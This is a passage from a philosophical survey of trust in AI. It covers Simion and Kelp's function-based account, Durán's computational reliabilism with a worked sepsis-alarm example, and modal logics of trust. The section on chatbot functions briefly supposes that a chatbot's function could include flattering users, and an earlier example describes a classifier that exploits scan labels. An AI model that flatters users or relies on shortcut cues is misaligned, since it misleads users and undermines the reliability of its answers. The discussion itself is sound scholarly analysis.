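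The word "selected" causes a difficulty, however. Training is also a kind of selection, because software repeatedly adjusts the classifier and keeps the changes that reduce its errors. Reading the label reduced the errors, so training kept that behaviour. If the classifier's function comes from its own training, it works just as it was selected to work and would have to count as trustworthy on this account. Simion and Kelp write about the history of a type, which points to the first verdict, but they do not say why a program's own training should count for less.

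A defender of reliability could add that the company tested the classifier badly. Separate results for each hospital, or a test with the labels covered, would have shown that it was unreliable too. It also doesn't meet Pritchard's requirement that a trustworthy thing could not easily have failed. Even so, Simion and Kelp's account gives testers a reason to choose these tests, because a program for recognising tumours should still recognise them when the name in the corner changes.

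### Systems with a harmful purpose

YouTube's recommender system chooses videos to keep people watching. J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup object that it could fulfil this function perfectly while promoting conspiracy theories, and that Simion and Kelp would then have to call it trustworthy. Carter considers limiting the account to systems whose function is to represent the world accurately, such as cancer detectors. But that would exclude AlphaCode, whose function is to write useful code and which can surely be trustworthy.

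Kelp and Simion agree that the limit would be a mistake and accept the consequence that the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching. They compare it to a gang member who swiftly carries out a killing his boss has ordered, which counts towards his being a trustworthy gang member. Moral norms may tell us to modify the recommender or stop using it, but on their view these norms don't affect how trustworthy it is.

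The comparison works because we think of the boss as the one who trusts the gang member. We would not tell the intended victim that the man is trustworthy. A viewer who asks whether YouTube's recommendations are trustworthy is not asking whether they will keep her watching. Kelp and Simion can say that the recommender is not trustworthy when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, since it has no such function. But a bicycle pump has no such function either, so this verdict does not capture what is wrong with the recommender in particular. It also fits badly with the example of Ann, where the question of trustworthiness did not arise because there was no obligation.

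Nyrup proposes that a system's obligations come from the norms that should govern the social practice it takes part in, such as medical diagnosis. Kelp and Simion reply that if the practice exists to recommend watchable videos, the recommender still counts as trustworthy. Nyrup suggests defining social practices as patterns of behaviour that benefit everyone or let people hold each other accountable. Kelp and Simion answer that recommending videos might then not be a social practice at all. They also doubt that a machine becomes subject to moral norms by taking over a human role, since the machines that replaced factory workers did not.

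Their reply weakens the explanation of the lists. Under the EU guidelines, every system should be fair and attentive to society's well-being, whatever it is for. Simion and Kelp can ask for these only where they contribute to the system's function, so their account supports a weaker list than the EU's.

### What a chatbot is for

Most of Simion and Kelp's examples have one main job, but a language model has many, so its function is less obvious. Philosophers have considered what that function is in a separate debate, about whether a model's internal states represent things in the world or only patterns in text. That question, like the one about trust, depends on what counts as success for the model.

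One way to identify a language model's function is to look at how it was trained. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that developers first train a model to predict what comes next in human writing. On this approach, the function of a model with no further training is to produce probable text. Many developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers. If the raters reward honest and helpful answers, the model can also acquire the task of getting facts right.

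The paper illustrates the difference with an imaginary case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" succeeds at predicting text but fails to state the fact. If we apply Simion and Kelp's account to this case, the answer counts for the model's trustworthiness as a text predictor and against its trustworthiness as a source of information. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) similarly separate a model's proximate functions from its ultimate ones, which could include describing the world accurately.

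*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) instead bases function on people's intentions, proposing that an AI system has the function of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if its training rewarded only text prediction. This fits the interests of users, who care about the answers they get today. But someone may use a chatbot to pick winning lottery numbers. It is fair to say that the chatbot is not trustworthy at this, but strange to say that it has an obligation to do it because one customer used it that way.

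Under Simion and Kelp's approach, we would ask why chatbots continue to exist. Accurate answers are probably part of the reason. But if people also return to a chatbot because it flatters them, and the company benefits, then flattery could be one of its etiological functions. A designer's wish for frankness would not change that, because history overrides design. If accuracy is also an etiological function, the two may conflict, and Simion and Kelp provide no rule for conflicts between functions that arise from the same history.

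Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI* (2023), imagines a more flexible system that learns a new and useful task on its own. Neither its designers nor its history gave it this function, so on Simion and Kelp's account it has no obligation to perform the task and cannot be trustworthy at it. Choi thinks it can be, because doing good beyond one's duty should also count towards trustworthiness.

Kelp and Simion reply that, on the most common view of such acts, there is still an obligation, though perhaps one that it makes no sense to enforce. Where there is no obligation, they doubt that the extra good affects trustworthiness. A nursery that gives each child a sticker on Friday may be nicer than its rival without being more trustworthy. One that serves more fruit may be more trustworthy, but only because moral and social norms already require nurseries to provide healthy food. Their reply is plausible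 for nurseries, but the flexible system has only functional norms, and its new task is not yet among its functions. The task may become one over time if it helps to keep the system in use.

### Whether a machine can owe anything

Choi also questions the step from functions to obligations. Suppose a bioengineer designs a woman to want to spend her life navigating vehicles, and her skill at it keeps her alive. Navigating is her function by both design and history, yet she has no obligation to do it. Choi sees no reason to treat the software in a satellite navigation device differently.

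Choi considers several ways to fill the gap. A favourable attitude to navigating well would make it rational for the software to navigate, but would not oblige it to. The obligation might instead come from a duty to protect its own existence, as in one of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. But we would then have to explain that duty, and a machine that would survive without working would have no duty to work. Simion and Kelp cannot appeal to virtue, because they reject virtue-based accounts as too anthropocentric.

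Kelp and Simion reply that a thing ought to fulfil its function only when it is working normally in normal conditions. A navigation device that nobody installs in a car, or that sits in a car nobody drives, therefore violates no norm. This answers an objection about idle devices, but Choi's bioengineered woman has no obligation to navigate even if she is healthy, rested and sitting in a car.

A heart ought to pump blood and a washing machine ought to drain, but neither owes this to anyone. If Simion and Kelp mean only this kind of "ought", then "obligation" is a strong word for a standard of performance, and their account looks like a refined theory of reliability. ISO and IEC define a reliable system as one that performs "as required", and Simion and Kelp can be read as explaining where the requirement comes from. Even on that reading, their account adds something to a check against the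 maker's specification, because the program that cannot detect common tumours meets its specification perfectly and still fails their test.

Simion and Kelp do not accept that this is all they offer. The philosopher Fei Song objects that if AI can be trustworthy in the full sense, it must also be able to betray us, which seems wrong. Simion and Kelp respond with Hawley's example of a colleague, John, who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. We may predict that he will do so tomorrow, but we have no right to demand it. They suggest that reliance involves only expectations about what someone will do, while trust involves expectations about what someone should do. Since functions generate norms for AI, we can have expectations about what it should do too, so perhaps it can betray us. They add that we ordinarily speak of trusting a car, so anyone who says that we cannot must explain why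 we are all mistaken.

The distinction between the two expectations is useful, but it does not let them explain betrayal. The owner of a new washing machine is entitled to say that it should drain. When it doesn't, she complains to the shop, but she doesn't feel betrayed by the machine.

Kelp and Simion also argue on practical grounds that a theory of trustworthiness should allow current AI to be trustworthy. Some AI systems now diagnose certain cancers better than doctors do, and patients who do not trust them may refuse to rely on them. But the benefit to patients is a reason to persuade them to use accurate systems, and Ryan could do that while calling those systems reliable rather than trustworthy.

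Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, keeps good will as a condition but applies it to a network that includes the technology, its designers, the company and the surrounding institutions. The technology has to be reliable and the people trustworthy. This fits the washing machine case better because it gives the customer someone to complain to. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026) return to the idea in *Beyond the algorithm*.

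Kelp and Simion object to Song that a network can inflict racist or sexist injustice even if everyone in it means well and every machine is reliable, and that we should not trust such a network. The objection is serious, but it is hard to reconcile with their defence of the recommender, where the harm a system did had no bearing on its trustworthiness as long as it fulfilled its function. They could reply that a network includes people, who have moral obligations that software lacks. But then the network's trustworthiness depends on what its people owe to others, much as Song proposed.

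## Computational reliabilism: grounds for relying on an opaque system

On Simion and Kelp's account, a trustworthy cancer detector is disposed to recognise tumours in the proper way, but a doctor usually cannot inspect the program for that disposition. Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that she can still be justified in believing its output, provided a reliable process produced it. This position, called computational reliabilism, is about when to believe an output, so it concerns reliance and leaves open what trust would add.

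### From espresso to simulations

Durán first developed the position with Nico Formanek, for computer simulations. Their *Grounds for trust* (2018) starts from a problem raised by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is epistemically opaque to people who do not know all the steps that matter to its result. The computer may discard the steps too quickly for them to see, or they may have access to the steps but be unable to check them all. A programmer who knows the hardware could account for every step of a program that prints "hello world", but no one could do this for most programs in science. If justification required checking every step, we would not be justified in believing the results of those programs.

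Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by adapting Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. Tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good if a reliable machine made today's good cup than if a bad machine made it by luck. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works. In the same way, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, even though it sometimes gives wrong results.

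Standard reliabilism does not require the believer to have evidence that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek object that this does not explain why scientists put so much work into testing their simulations. They therefore add that a researcher who considers a testing method reliable must be able to give reasons for thinking so. Those reasons may depend on other methods that also need support, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

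### The indicators and their revision

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models and see whether they give the same result. One team, for example, compared two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy. "Robustness" here means agreement between models, whereas engineers usually mean that one system keeps working when conditions change.
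- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. Programmers keep methods that have worked and drop those that have failed.
- Expert knowledge, meaning the judgement of people who know the subject or the software.

These sources differ in strength. Durán and Formanek often treat verification and validation as decisive, but consider expert knowledge weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic. Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the theory to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They are most interested in expert knowledge, since doctors make the final decisions and use information that no medical theory captures.

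In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) regroups the indicators into three types. Technical performance includes the first three sources and factors such as how developers collect their data. Scientific practice covers expert knowledge and the use of established theories. The third type, the "social construction of reliability", consists of debate, replication and other scrutiny by people who did not build the program.

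Durán looks beyond technical performance mainly because of a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminal or non-criminal from over 1,850 ID photos. Its AUC was 0.954, which means that it had about a 95% chance of ranking a random criminal above a random non-criminal. Durán takes the figure to mean that the program was right about 95% of the time, which is a different measure, but the score is high on either reading. When Wu and Zhang retrained the program with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán replies that what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the program contained nothing about either, so nobody was justified in believing that a suspect was a criminal because of the shape of his mouth.

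That verdict is right, but it is hard to reconcile with Durán's definition of a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time. The program would meet this definition if it stayed accurate on new faces. Durán doubts that it would on a larger and more varied set of photos, and if he is right, the program is unreliable. If it did stay accurate, he would need fit with scientific knowledge to be part of what justifies a belief, and computational reliabilism would then demand more than reliability in the ordinary sense.

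An example from drug research shows why social scrutiny matters. The AI system BenevolentAI identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19, using medical data and published research. Other scientists warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and the team agreed to be cautious with patients at risk. The system had passed its technical checks and made good use of medical knowledge, but outside critics were needed to establish which patients its suggestion was sound for.

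### The dispute with transparency

The rival view is that we are justified in believing an output only if we can see how the system arrived at it. Since nobody can read a large neural network directly, researchers often use a second program to explain its outputs. One such program, LIME, builds a simple model of how the system behaves on cases similar to the one being explained. If the system diagnoses flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

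Durán and Jongsma object that this leads to a regress. The explanation is useful only if the second program represents the first correctly, and we may be unable to see inside the second program either. A third program could explain the second, but the same doubt would apply to it.

The regress does not affect models that people can read directly, such as a short list of if-then rules. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends using only interpretable models in medicine, but Durán and Jongsma reply that this may defeat the purpose of having AI. Like transparency, computational reliabilism faces a regress, because it has its own chain of methods that support other methods. A defender of LIME could end the regress by testing LIME on models whose workings are already known, which would make its explanations one more indicator of reliability.

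Durán and Jongsma come close to accepting this when they write that transparency is "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an opaque algorithm is reliable. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that this is hard to reconcile with Durán and Jongsma's claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, repeat that claim without withdrawing the statement that transparency is necessary.

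It seems more plausible that transparency is useful but not required. Validation on more scans from the same two hospitals would not expose the tumour classifier that relies on the hospital's name in the corner of each scan, but an explanation that highlighted the corner would. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that when a model depends on the wrong features, luck is built into the way we form our beliefs. A patient at the cancer centre who believes the classifier's result may have a belief that is true and, for a reliabilist, justified, but she does not know that she has a tumour.

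### One alarm in a neonatal ward

Durán and Jongsma discuss a program that predicts whether a premature baby will develop late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Suppose it raises an alarm about a baby who has no symptoms yet. The doctor knows that in tests the program caught 90% of infections and raised false alarms for 10% of the babies who stayed healthy. Even if both rates hold in her hospital, she cannot tell how likely this baby is to fall ill without also knowing how common the infection is, as these invented figures show.

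| | Hospital where developers tested the program | The doctor's hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Babies | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Babies who develop sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 18 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 50% | 16% |

An alarm means a 50% risk of sepsis in the first hospital, but about 16% in the doctor's hospital. She would be justified in believing that the baby's risk is well above the usual 2%, but not that the baby will probably fall ill. If the program raises no alarm, the risk is about 0.2%, because 2 of the 884 babies without an alarm develop sepsis.

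The doctor also has to know what the program predicts. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied a program that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. This matched the records, but Durán notes that doctors expect such a score to assume the same care for everyone, whereas the patients in the records had received different care. A doctor who took "low risk" to mean "needs little care" could endanger a patient with asthma. Similarly, if doctors gave some babies in the sepsis data antibiotics early, a low score may partly reflect the treatment.

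Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, list further checks. Developers should have tested the program outside the hospital where they built it and reported results for relevant subgroups. Its probabilities should be calibrated, so that about 16 in 100 babies with a score of 16% develop sepsis. Someone should monitor its performance and tell users when an update changes it.

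They apply these checks to the doctor and the program together, since the doctor may overrule an alarm. Her involvement does not guarantee a better result. They cite a review of more than 100 studies in which people working with AI often did better than people alone, but on average did not beat the better of the person or the AI alone. So the hospital should also record whether its doctors improve on the program when they overrule it.

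No doctor could do all of this herself. Durán and Jongsma ask that she at least understand the input data and its quality, and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. They add that she should be aware of the limits of her experience and of any decline in her skills, so that she does not rely too much on the program. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that a responsible assessment of reliability must be relative to the person making it and typically needs institutions to divide the work. For example, the hospital's statisticians could check the calibration and give the doctor a figure she can use.

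### Which patients count

The 16% is an average over all alarms in the ward. But the baby also belongs to narrower groups, such as babies born before 28 weeks or babies with a feeding tube, and the share of correct alarms may differ in each. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach observed in 1949 that one event can belong to many classes, which give it different probabilities.

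*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this is not really a problem, because people construct probabilities and so need not look for the one true probability that this baby will fall ill. The doctor must still choose a figure to act on. Durán prefers to define reliability by what an algorithm would usually do over an appropriate range of cases, rather than by its past record, but someone must then decide which range is appropriate. Medical knowledge can help, for example by showing that gestational age affects the risk of infection. But narrower groups contain fewer babies, and if the tests included only four like this one, the doctor could learn almost nothing from the results for those four.

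A program's record can also go out of date. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that diagnoses how serious a patient's cancer is. A toxic factory raises the risk in one neighbourhood, so the program rightly treats unclear scans from patients who live there as signs of serious cancer. Five years later the factory has closed, but the program still does this, and some patients have unnecessary surgery. The mistake is hard to notice, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can tell that it was harmless. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment, and that Durán and Jongsma's indicators would not.

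Durán and Jongsma reply to critics that the list of indicators was never meant to be complete. They accept one reviewer's suggestion to add measures of a program's uncertainty, and they could add randomised trials in the same way. Durán also acknowledges that a program may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the judgement of local doctors.

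This answers the objection, but it makes the theory less informative. If any good evidence can join the list, a critic cannot show that the list leaves something out, and a doctor cannot tell from it when she has enough evidence. Durán assigns no weights to the indicators. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers disagreements between a doctor and a model. Computational reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable, but the paper concludes that this cannot yet settle such disagreements, partly because most experts do not claim that the models are superior to doctors.

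### What a missed infection costs

Even with an agreed risk of 16%, two good doctors may act differently. Durán and Jongsma describe some who would give antibiotics at once and others who would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups put safety first. Suppose that waiting, if the baby does develop sepsis, is k times as bad as giving antibiotics to a baby who does not need them. If the probability of sepsis is p, the expected harm is k × p from waiting and 1 − p from treating. Treatment is then the better choice when

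p > 1/(1 + k).

Two doctors can agree completely about how reliable the program is and still make different decisions about this baby. A doctor who sets k at 9 should treat any baby whose risk is above 10%, so she treats this one, while a colleague who sets k at 4 should treat only above 20%, so he waits.

Durán and Jongsma accept this, holding that a justified belief about a patient does not by itself justify a treatment. Véliz and colleagues are more worried about programs that make such choices without showing them. A program that recommends chemotherapy may have weighed pain against a longer life in a way the patient would reject. Durán and Jongsma propose that programs offer several treatments, with their risks, for doctor and patient to discuss. The sepsis program could likewise report a probability instead of raising an alarm, which already assumes some value of k. Values that entered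 earlier, for example when developers decided what counts as a healthy body, are harder to remove.

Schmidt and Blatt go further and argue that even assessing reliability requires considering the ethical stakes. This is plausible if "reliable" means "reliable enough to use". An error rate of 2% may be acceptable in a program that sorts appointment requests but not in one that rules out cancer.

### Reliance plus an "extra factor"

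Computational reliabilism mostly concerns reliance. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey the wider debate and treat trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as good will, commitment or responsibility. They argue that we should settle whether AI is reliable before asking whether it can have the extra factor.

They divide those who reject trust in AI by whether they consider it impossible or undesirable, though many hold both views. Ryan argues that trusting AI is a category mistake. Joshua Hatherley also thinks it impossible, because trusting people means judging that they ought to do something, and AI cannot have obligations. Joanna Bryson holds that trust is a relation between peers, and warns that companies could use talk of trust in AI to escape liability. Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt fear that such talk would erode the moral trust that patients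 place in doctors.

Durán and Pozzi sort the defenders of trust in AI into four groups. Georg Starke and colleagues credit AI with minimal agency. They compare AI to the Berlin key, which helps enforce a rule because its owner can remove it only after locking the door. It is doubtful that such agency could support responsibility. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò leave out moral expectations and count reliance without monitoring as a simple form of trust. Durán and Pozzi ask why giving up monitoring should turn reliance into trust.

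Philip Nickel argues that a doctor trusts an AI system when she gives it some authority over a decision and expects it to work as it should, but that the resulting obligation falls on the people who made it. Margit Sutrop holds that only those people, and the institutions responsible for the system, are objects of trust. Durán and Pozzi object that developers cannot always foresee what a learning system will do. Still, Nickel's and Sutrop's proposals fit computational reliabilism well, because the doctor's justification depends on what other people have tested and reported. If the company that sold the sepsis program had concealed a failed validation study, she would have a grievance against the company, whether or not the program had any agency.

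## Modal logics that treat trust as an attitude of one agent to another

Nobody can prove that Durán and Pozzi's "extra factor" is present, or have a computer check for it, without an exact definition. Logicians who study multi-agent systems, in which several people, robots or programs act in a shared environment, have proposed such definitions. Like Baier, they treat trust as an attitude of one agent to another, whereas other logics treat it as a property of a process. An agent in this field is anything that acts and to which the logic assigns beliefs, goals or intentions, so a robot can be an agent by stipulation. This section examines how much each definition has to stipulate.

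Suppose that Ana, a pharmacist, is waiting for a delivery robot to bring her a box of insulin before she closes at six.

### How to write "Ana believes that"

A modal operator is a symbol that goes in front of a sentence to make a new sentence, as "Ana believes that" does. If p is "the box is on board" and a stands for Ana, then Bₐp means that Ana believes the box is on board. Whether p is true determines whether "not p" is true, but not whether Bₐp is true, because Ana may believe p when it is false or have no opinion about it.

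Possible worlds give the operator a precise meaning. Suppose only two facts matter, whether the box is on board (p) and whether the road is clear (q), which makes four worlds. Ana has seen a photo of the box on board but knows nothing about the road, so two of the four worlds fit her beliefs. Bₐp is true because p is true in both. Her lack of an opinion about the road is written ¬Bₐq ∧ ¬Bₐ¬q, where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The real world may be neither of the two, since the photo may show somebody else's box. An operator K for knowledge works the same way, except that the real world must be among those the agent considers possible.

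Operators can also be stacked. With r for the robot, BₐBᵣp means that Ana believes the robot believes that the box is on board. The usual logic of belief assumes that agents never believe a contradiction, draw every logical consequence of what they believe, and are aware of what they do and do not believe. These assumptions are idealisations when applied to Ana. Every agent in such a logic also believes at least the logical truths, so the logic cannot describe an agent with no beliefs. Using it for the robot therefore assumes an answer to the philosophical question of whether the robot has beliefs.

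### Liau's logic: from a report to a belief

One way to define trust is by what it allows the truster to conclude. Liau took this approach in *Belief, information acquisition, and trust in multi-agent systems* (2003). The logic has three operators: Bᵢp for "i believes p", Iᵢⱼp for "j has informed i that p", and Tᵢⱼp for "i trusts j's judgement about p". Dastani, Herzig and colleagues (2005), in *Inferring Trust*, restate its central axiom, in which the arrow means "if … then":

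(BᵢIᵢⱼp ∧ Tᵢⱼp) → Bᵢp

If agent i believes that agent j informed i of p, and i trusts j about p, then i believes p. For example, if Ana knows that a robot sent her the message "the box is at your door" and she trusts it about that, she believes that the box is there. The axiom also implies that if she knows the robot sent the message but does not believe that the box is there, she does not trust the robot on this point.

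The logic does not define what trust consists of. It analyses belief through possible worlds, as above, but for trust it simply gives each world a list of the propositions on which i trusts j. Dastani and colleagues observe that the logic covers the consequences of trust but little about its origin, so they add topics and questions. In their example, an investor who wants to know the interest rate has found three financial websites. He asks each site for an exchange rate that he already knows. If a site answers correctly, he trusts it about exchange rates, and therefore about interest rates, which belong to the same topic. Dastani and colleagues assume that no site has anything to gain by merely seeming trustworthy. The investor tests each site's reliability only once, and the strength of his conclusion about interest rates depends on how well the topic was chosen.

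Liau's logic can express "relied on but not trusted". The formula Bₐ(Iₐᵣp → p) ∧ ¬Tₐᵣp means that Ana believes the box is there if the robot reports it, but does not trust the robot about it. The two halves are consistent because the logic does not require p to be on the list of propositions about which Ana trusts the robot. However, the formula does not show what trust requires beyond Ana's belief.

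An optional axiom, "cautious trust", fills the gap:

Tᵢⱼp → Bᵢ[(Iᵢⱼp → Bⱼp) ∧ (Bⱼp → p)]

On this version, i trusts j only if i believes that j is sincere (j reports p only if j believes p) and competent (j believes p only if p is true). Suppose Ana thinks, as Pritchard does of language models, that the machine does not believe what it reports. She can still rely on its messages, but under the axiom she cannot trust them. So the logic can express what trust adds to reliance, provided that a trusted robot has beliefs. Without the axiom, the logic is closer to an account of reliance. In *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity*, Leturc and Bonnet class the logic with work on trust in reliability and offer a separate logic for sincerity.

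### Castelfranchi and Falcone's four conditions

Ana cares more about the robot's deliveries than about its messages. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, whose theory is a standard reference in work on multi-agent systems, define trust in someone's actions. By their definition, an agent i trusts an agent j to do α in order to achieve φ if i has φ as a goal and believes that j is able to do α, that j intends to do α, and that doing α would achieve φ.

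Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, a preliminary version of *A logic of trust and reputation* (2010), put each condition into symbols. They write ⊤ for a sentence that is always true and ⊥ for a contradiction. With B for belief as before, i trusts j if all four of these are true:

1. Prefᵢ Eventually φ. Among the possible futures, i prefers those in which φ comes true.
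2. Bᵢ ¬After(j:α) ⊥. The part "After(j:α) ⊥" means that a contradiction would hold after every possible performance of α by j, which can be so only if there is no such performance. Its negation therefore means that j can do α, and i believes this.
3. Bᵢ After(j:α) φ. i believes that φ will be true after j does α, however j does it.
4. Bᵢ Prefⱼ Does(j:α) ⊤. i believes that j prefers to do α here and now, which is how the logic defines an intention.

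Ana trusts the robot to deliver her insulin if she wants the insulin and believes that the robot can make the delivery, that the delivery will get her the insulin, and that the robot intends to make it. The desire separates trust from mere prediction, so a neighbour who predicts the robot's arrival equally well but has no use for insulin does not trust it.

The same language can describe reliance, by replacing the robot's intention with a prediction of what it will do:

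Prefₐ Eventually φ ∧ Bₐ Does(r:α) φ ∧ ¬Bₐ Prefᵣ Does(r:α) ⊤

Here Ana wants the insulin and believes that the robot will deliver it, but does not believe that it intends to. Someone who thinks of the robot as a mechanism, like a clock, might have this attitude. The formula makes sense only if an agent can do something without intending it. If we added the principle that agents do only what they intend, Ana's belief that the robot will deliver the insulin would commit her to believing that it intends to, and the formula would be a contradiction.

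A robot is easier to credit with an intention of this kind than with good will. We could treat the address at the top of the robot's task list as a preference for futures in which it goes there. An intention can have any motive, although Castelfranchi and Falcone connect the fourth condition with the trustee's "good will". The women who work for the sexist employer want fair treatment and believe that he can provide it and intends to. They meet all four conditions, and would still meet them after learning why he behaves well.

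Herzig and colleagues come closer to good will in their definition of dispositional trust, which is about what j would do whenever certain circumstances arose. In one version, the circumstance is that j believes i wants the action. Ana then believes that, from now on, if the robot believes she wants the delivery, it will intend to make it. In another version, j believes it has an obligation to act. These versions resemble the affective and normative accounts that Ryan describes, but they require only that j intend to act if it has the belief, not because it has it. A robot that intends to deliver to everyone on its list, whatever it believes about their wishes, therefore satisfies the conditional, and so does the employer if he always intends to treat the women well.

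These conditions define Ana's trust in the robot, which may rest on false beliefs. Removing the belief operators from the last three conditions would give a matching definition of trustworthiness: the robot can deliver, delivering would achieve Ana's goal, and the robot intends to deliver. Reliability does not require the intention.

In *A minimal logic of trust*, Herzig simplifies the four conditions for trustees that are "either a human or an artificial agent". An agent is able to act if it controls the relevant facts, and willing if it attempts to change them. These definitions make the logic easier to compute with, but they remove the distinction between reliance and trust. In this logic a fact changes only when an agent that controls it attempts to change it, so an alarm clock that rings at six would count as willing. Likewise, if Ana wants the insulin, expects it to arrive, and believes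 that only the robot controls whether it does, she has to believe that the robot is attempting to deliver it, and so she trusts the robot.

Herzig also defines distrust as the belief that j is able to do α but not willing, and mistrust as the absence of a belief that j is both able and willing. He describes mistrust as a form of ignorance, but his formula also covers cases where the truster knows that j is unable. If Ana knows that the robot can't do α because it has lost a wheel, and she does not think it unwilling, she mistrusts it without distrusting it.

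### Genco's logic: knowing that there is evidence

None of these definitions asks whether Ana has good grounds for her beliefs. Genco (2024), in *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust*, puts grounds at the centre. The logic combines a knowledge operator with formulas of the form j : A, which mean that j is a justification for A. For a to trust a program t with a task, one requirement is

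Kₐ j : A(t)

where A(t) is a suitable statement about the program, such as that it plans routes correctly. Ana has to know that there is a justification for this statement. Genco compares justifications to evidence in a court of law, which need not be conclusive. A mathematical proof would be excellent evidence, but only if it is available to her and she can understand it.

Genco's logic allows for the fact that a person may trust a program from the official website but not a pirated copy with exactly the same code. Suppose that the robot's maker sells its route planner, t, with test reports, and that a reseller offers the same planner under another name, s. In many logics, if Ana knows that t has some property, she also knows that s has it, because t and s are identical. Genco's logic blocks this step unless Ana knows that they are identical. It also lacks the usual rule that every theorem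 automatically has a justification. So even if an expert can prove that the two planners are the same, Ana may trust one and not the other.

Somebody who uses the reseller's copy because it is cheap, knowing of no evidence that it works, relies on it without trusting it in Genco's sense. This distinction does not assume that the program has intentions. Trust in this sense requires the user to know of evidence that the program works, much as Durán and Formanek ask researchers to be able to give reasons for considering a simulation reliable. The user's knowledge does not change the program, however. Both copies plan equally good routes and deserve trust to the same degree.

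### Probability thresholds

Ana will rarely be certain about a robot in traffic. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, start from Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory and add probabilities. They model the situation as a game in which the agents' actions and chance together determine what happens next. Each agent has goals and an intention that the others cannot see, and the intention fixes how the agent acts. An agent begins with probabilities for the others' goals and intentions and revises these probabilities as it watches the others act.

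Their running example is an investment game. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If she invests her money with him, he can turn the 15 dollars into 40, and then either share, leaving each with 20, or keep everything. Bob is either an "investor", who wants long-term profits, or an "opportunist", who always keeps the money. An investor shares if he is more than 70% sure that Alice is an active type, who invests 90% of the time, rather than a passive type, who invests 30% of the time. If he starts out two-thirds sure that she is active, her investing raises his confidence to (⅔ × 0.9) / (⅔ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0.3) = 6/7, or about 86%, so he shares.

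Huang and colleagues define two kinds of trust. Competence trust concerns what the trustee is able to do. For each course of events that Alice considers possible, we take the intention that would give the best chance of the outcome she wants, out of all those that Bob could legitimately form. We then average these chances, weighted by her beliefs. Disposition trust concerns what the trustee is willing to do, and uses the worst of the intentions that he might actually form:

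DT = Σ b(h) × min P(φ | h, x)

Here h is a course of events so far, b(h) is the probability the truster assigns to it, x is an intention the trustee might form after h, and φ is the desired outcome. The truster trusts the trustee at threshold q if the result is at least q.

After investing, Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to be an investor or an opportunist. Her competence trust that he will share is 1, since either type could do so, but her disposition trust is only ½. Her belief that he will share is lower, at 3/8, because she wrongly thinks an investor shares only three times in four. Her disposition trust exceeds her belief because the definition uses the intentions Bob would really form, which she cannot observe. Huang and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic and suggest using Alice's own estimates instead.

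The choice matters for the robot. Suppose it can intend either to drive straight to the pharmacy or to recharge first. Its probability of arriving by six is 0.9 with the first intention and 0.2 with the second. It forms the first intention 99% of the time, and Ana knows all these figures.

| Ana's attitude to "the insulin arrives by six" | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Competence trust | Best intention the robot could form | 0.9 |
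| Disposition trust | Worst intention it might form | 0.2 |
| Belief, once the robot has formed an intention she cannot see | 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.2 | about 0.89 |

At a threshold of 0.8, Ana believes that the insulin will arrive and trusts the robot's competence, but not its disposition. So this logic can also express "relied on but not trusted". The difference arises because belief uses the average case and disposition trust uses the worst case, and it has little to do with motives. Disposition trust is therefore a little like Pritchard's demand that a trustworthy thing could not easily have failed, but it is far stricter, since the value would still be 0.2 if the robot intended to recharge first only once in a million deliveries. Huang and colleagues advise modellers to give agents few possible intentions at each point, ideally one. If we use Ana's own estimates instead, as they suggest,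 her disposition trust becomes 0.89, the same as her belief, and trust does not differ from prediction in this example.

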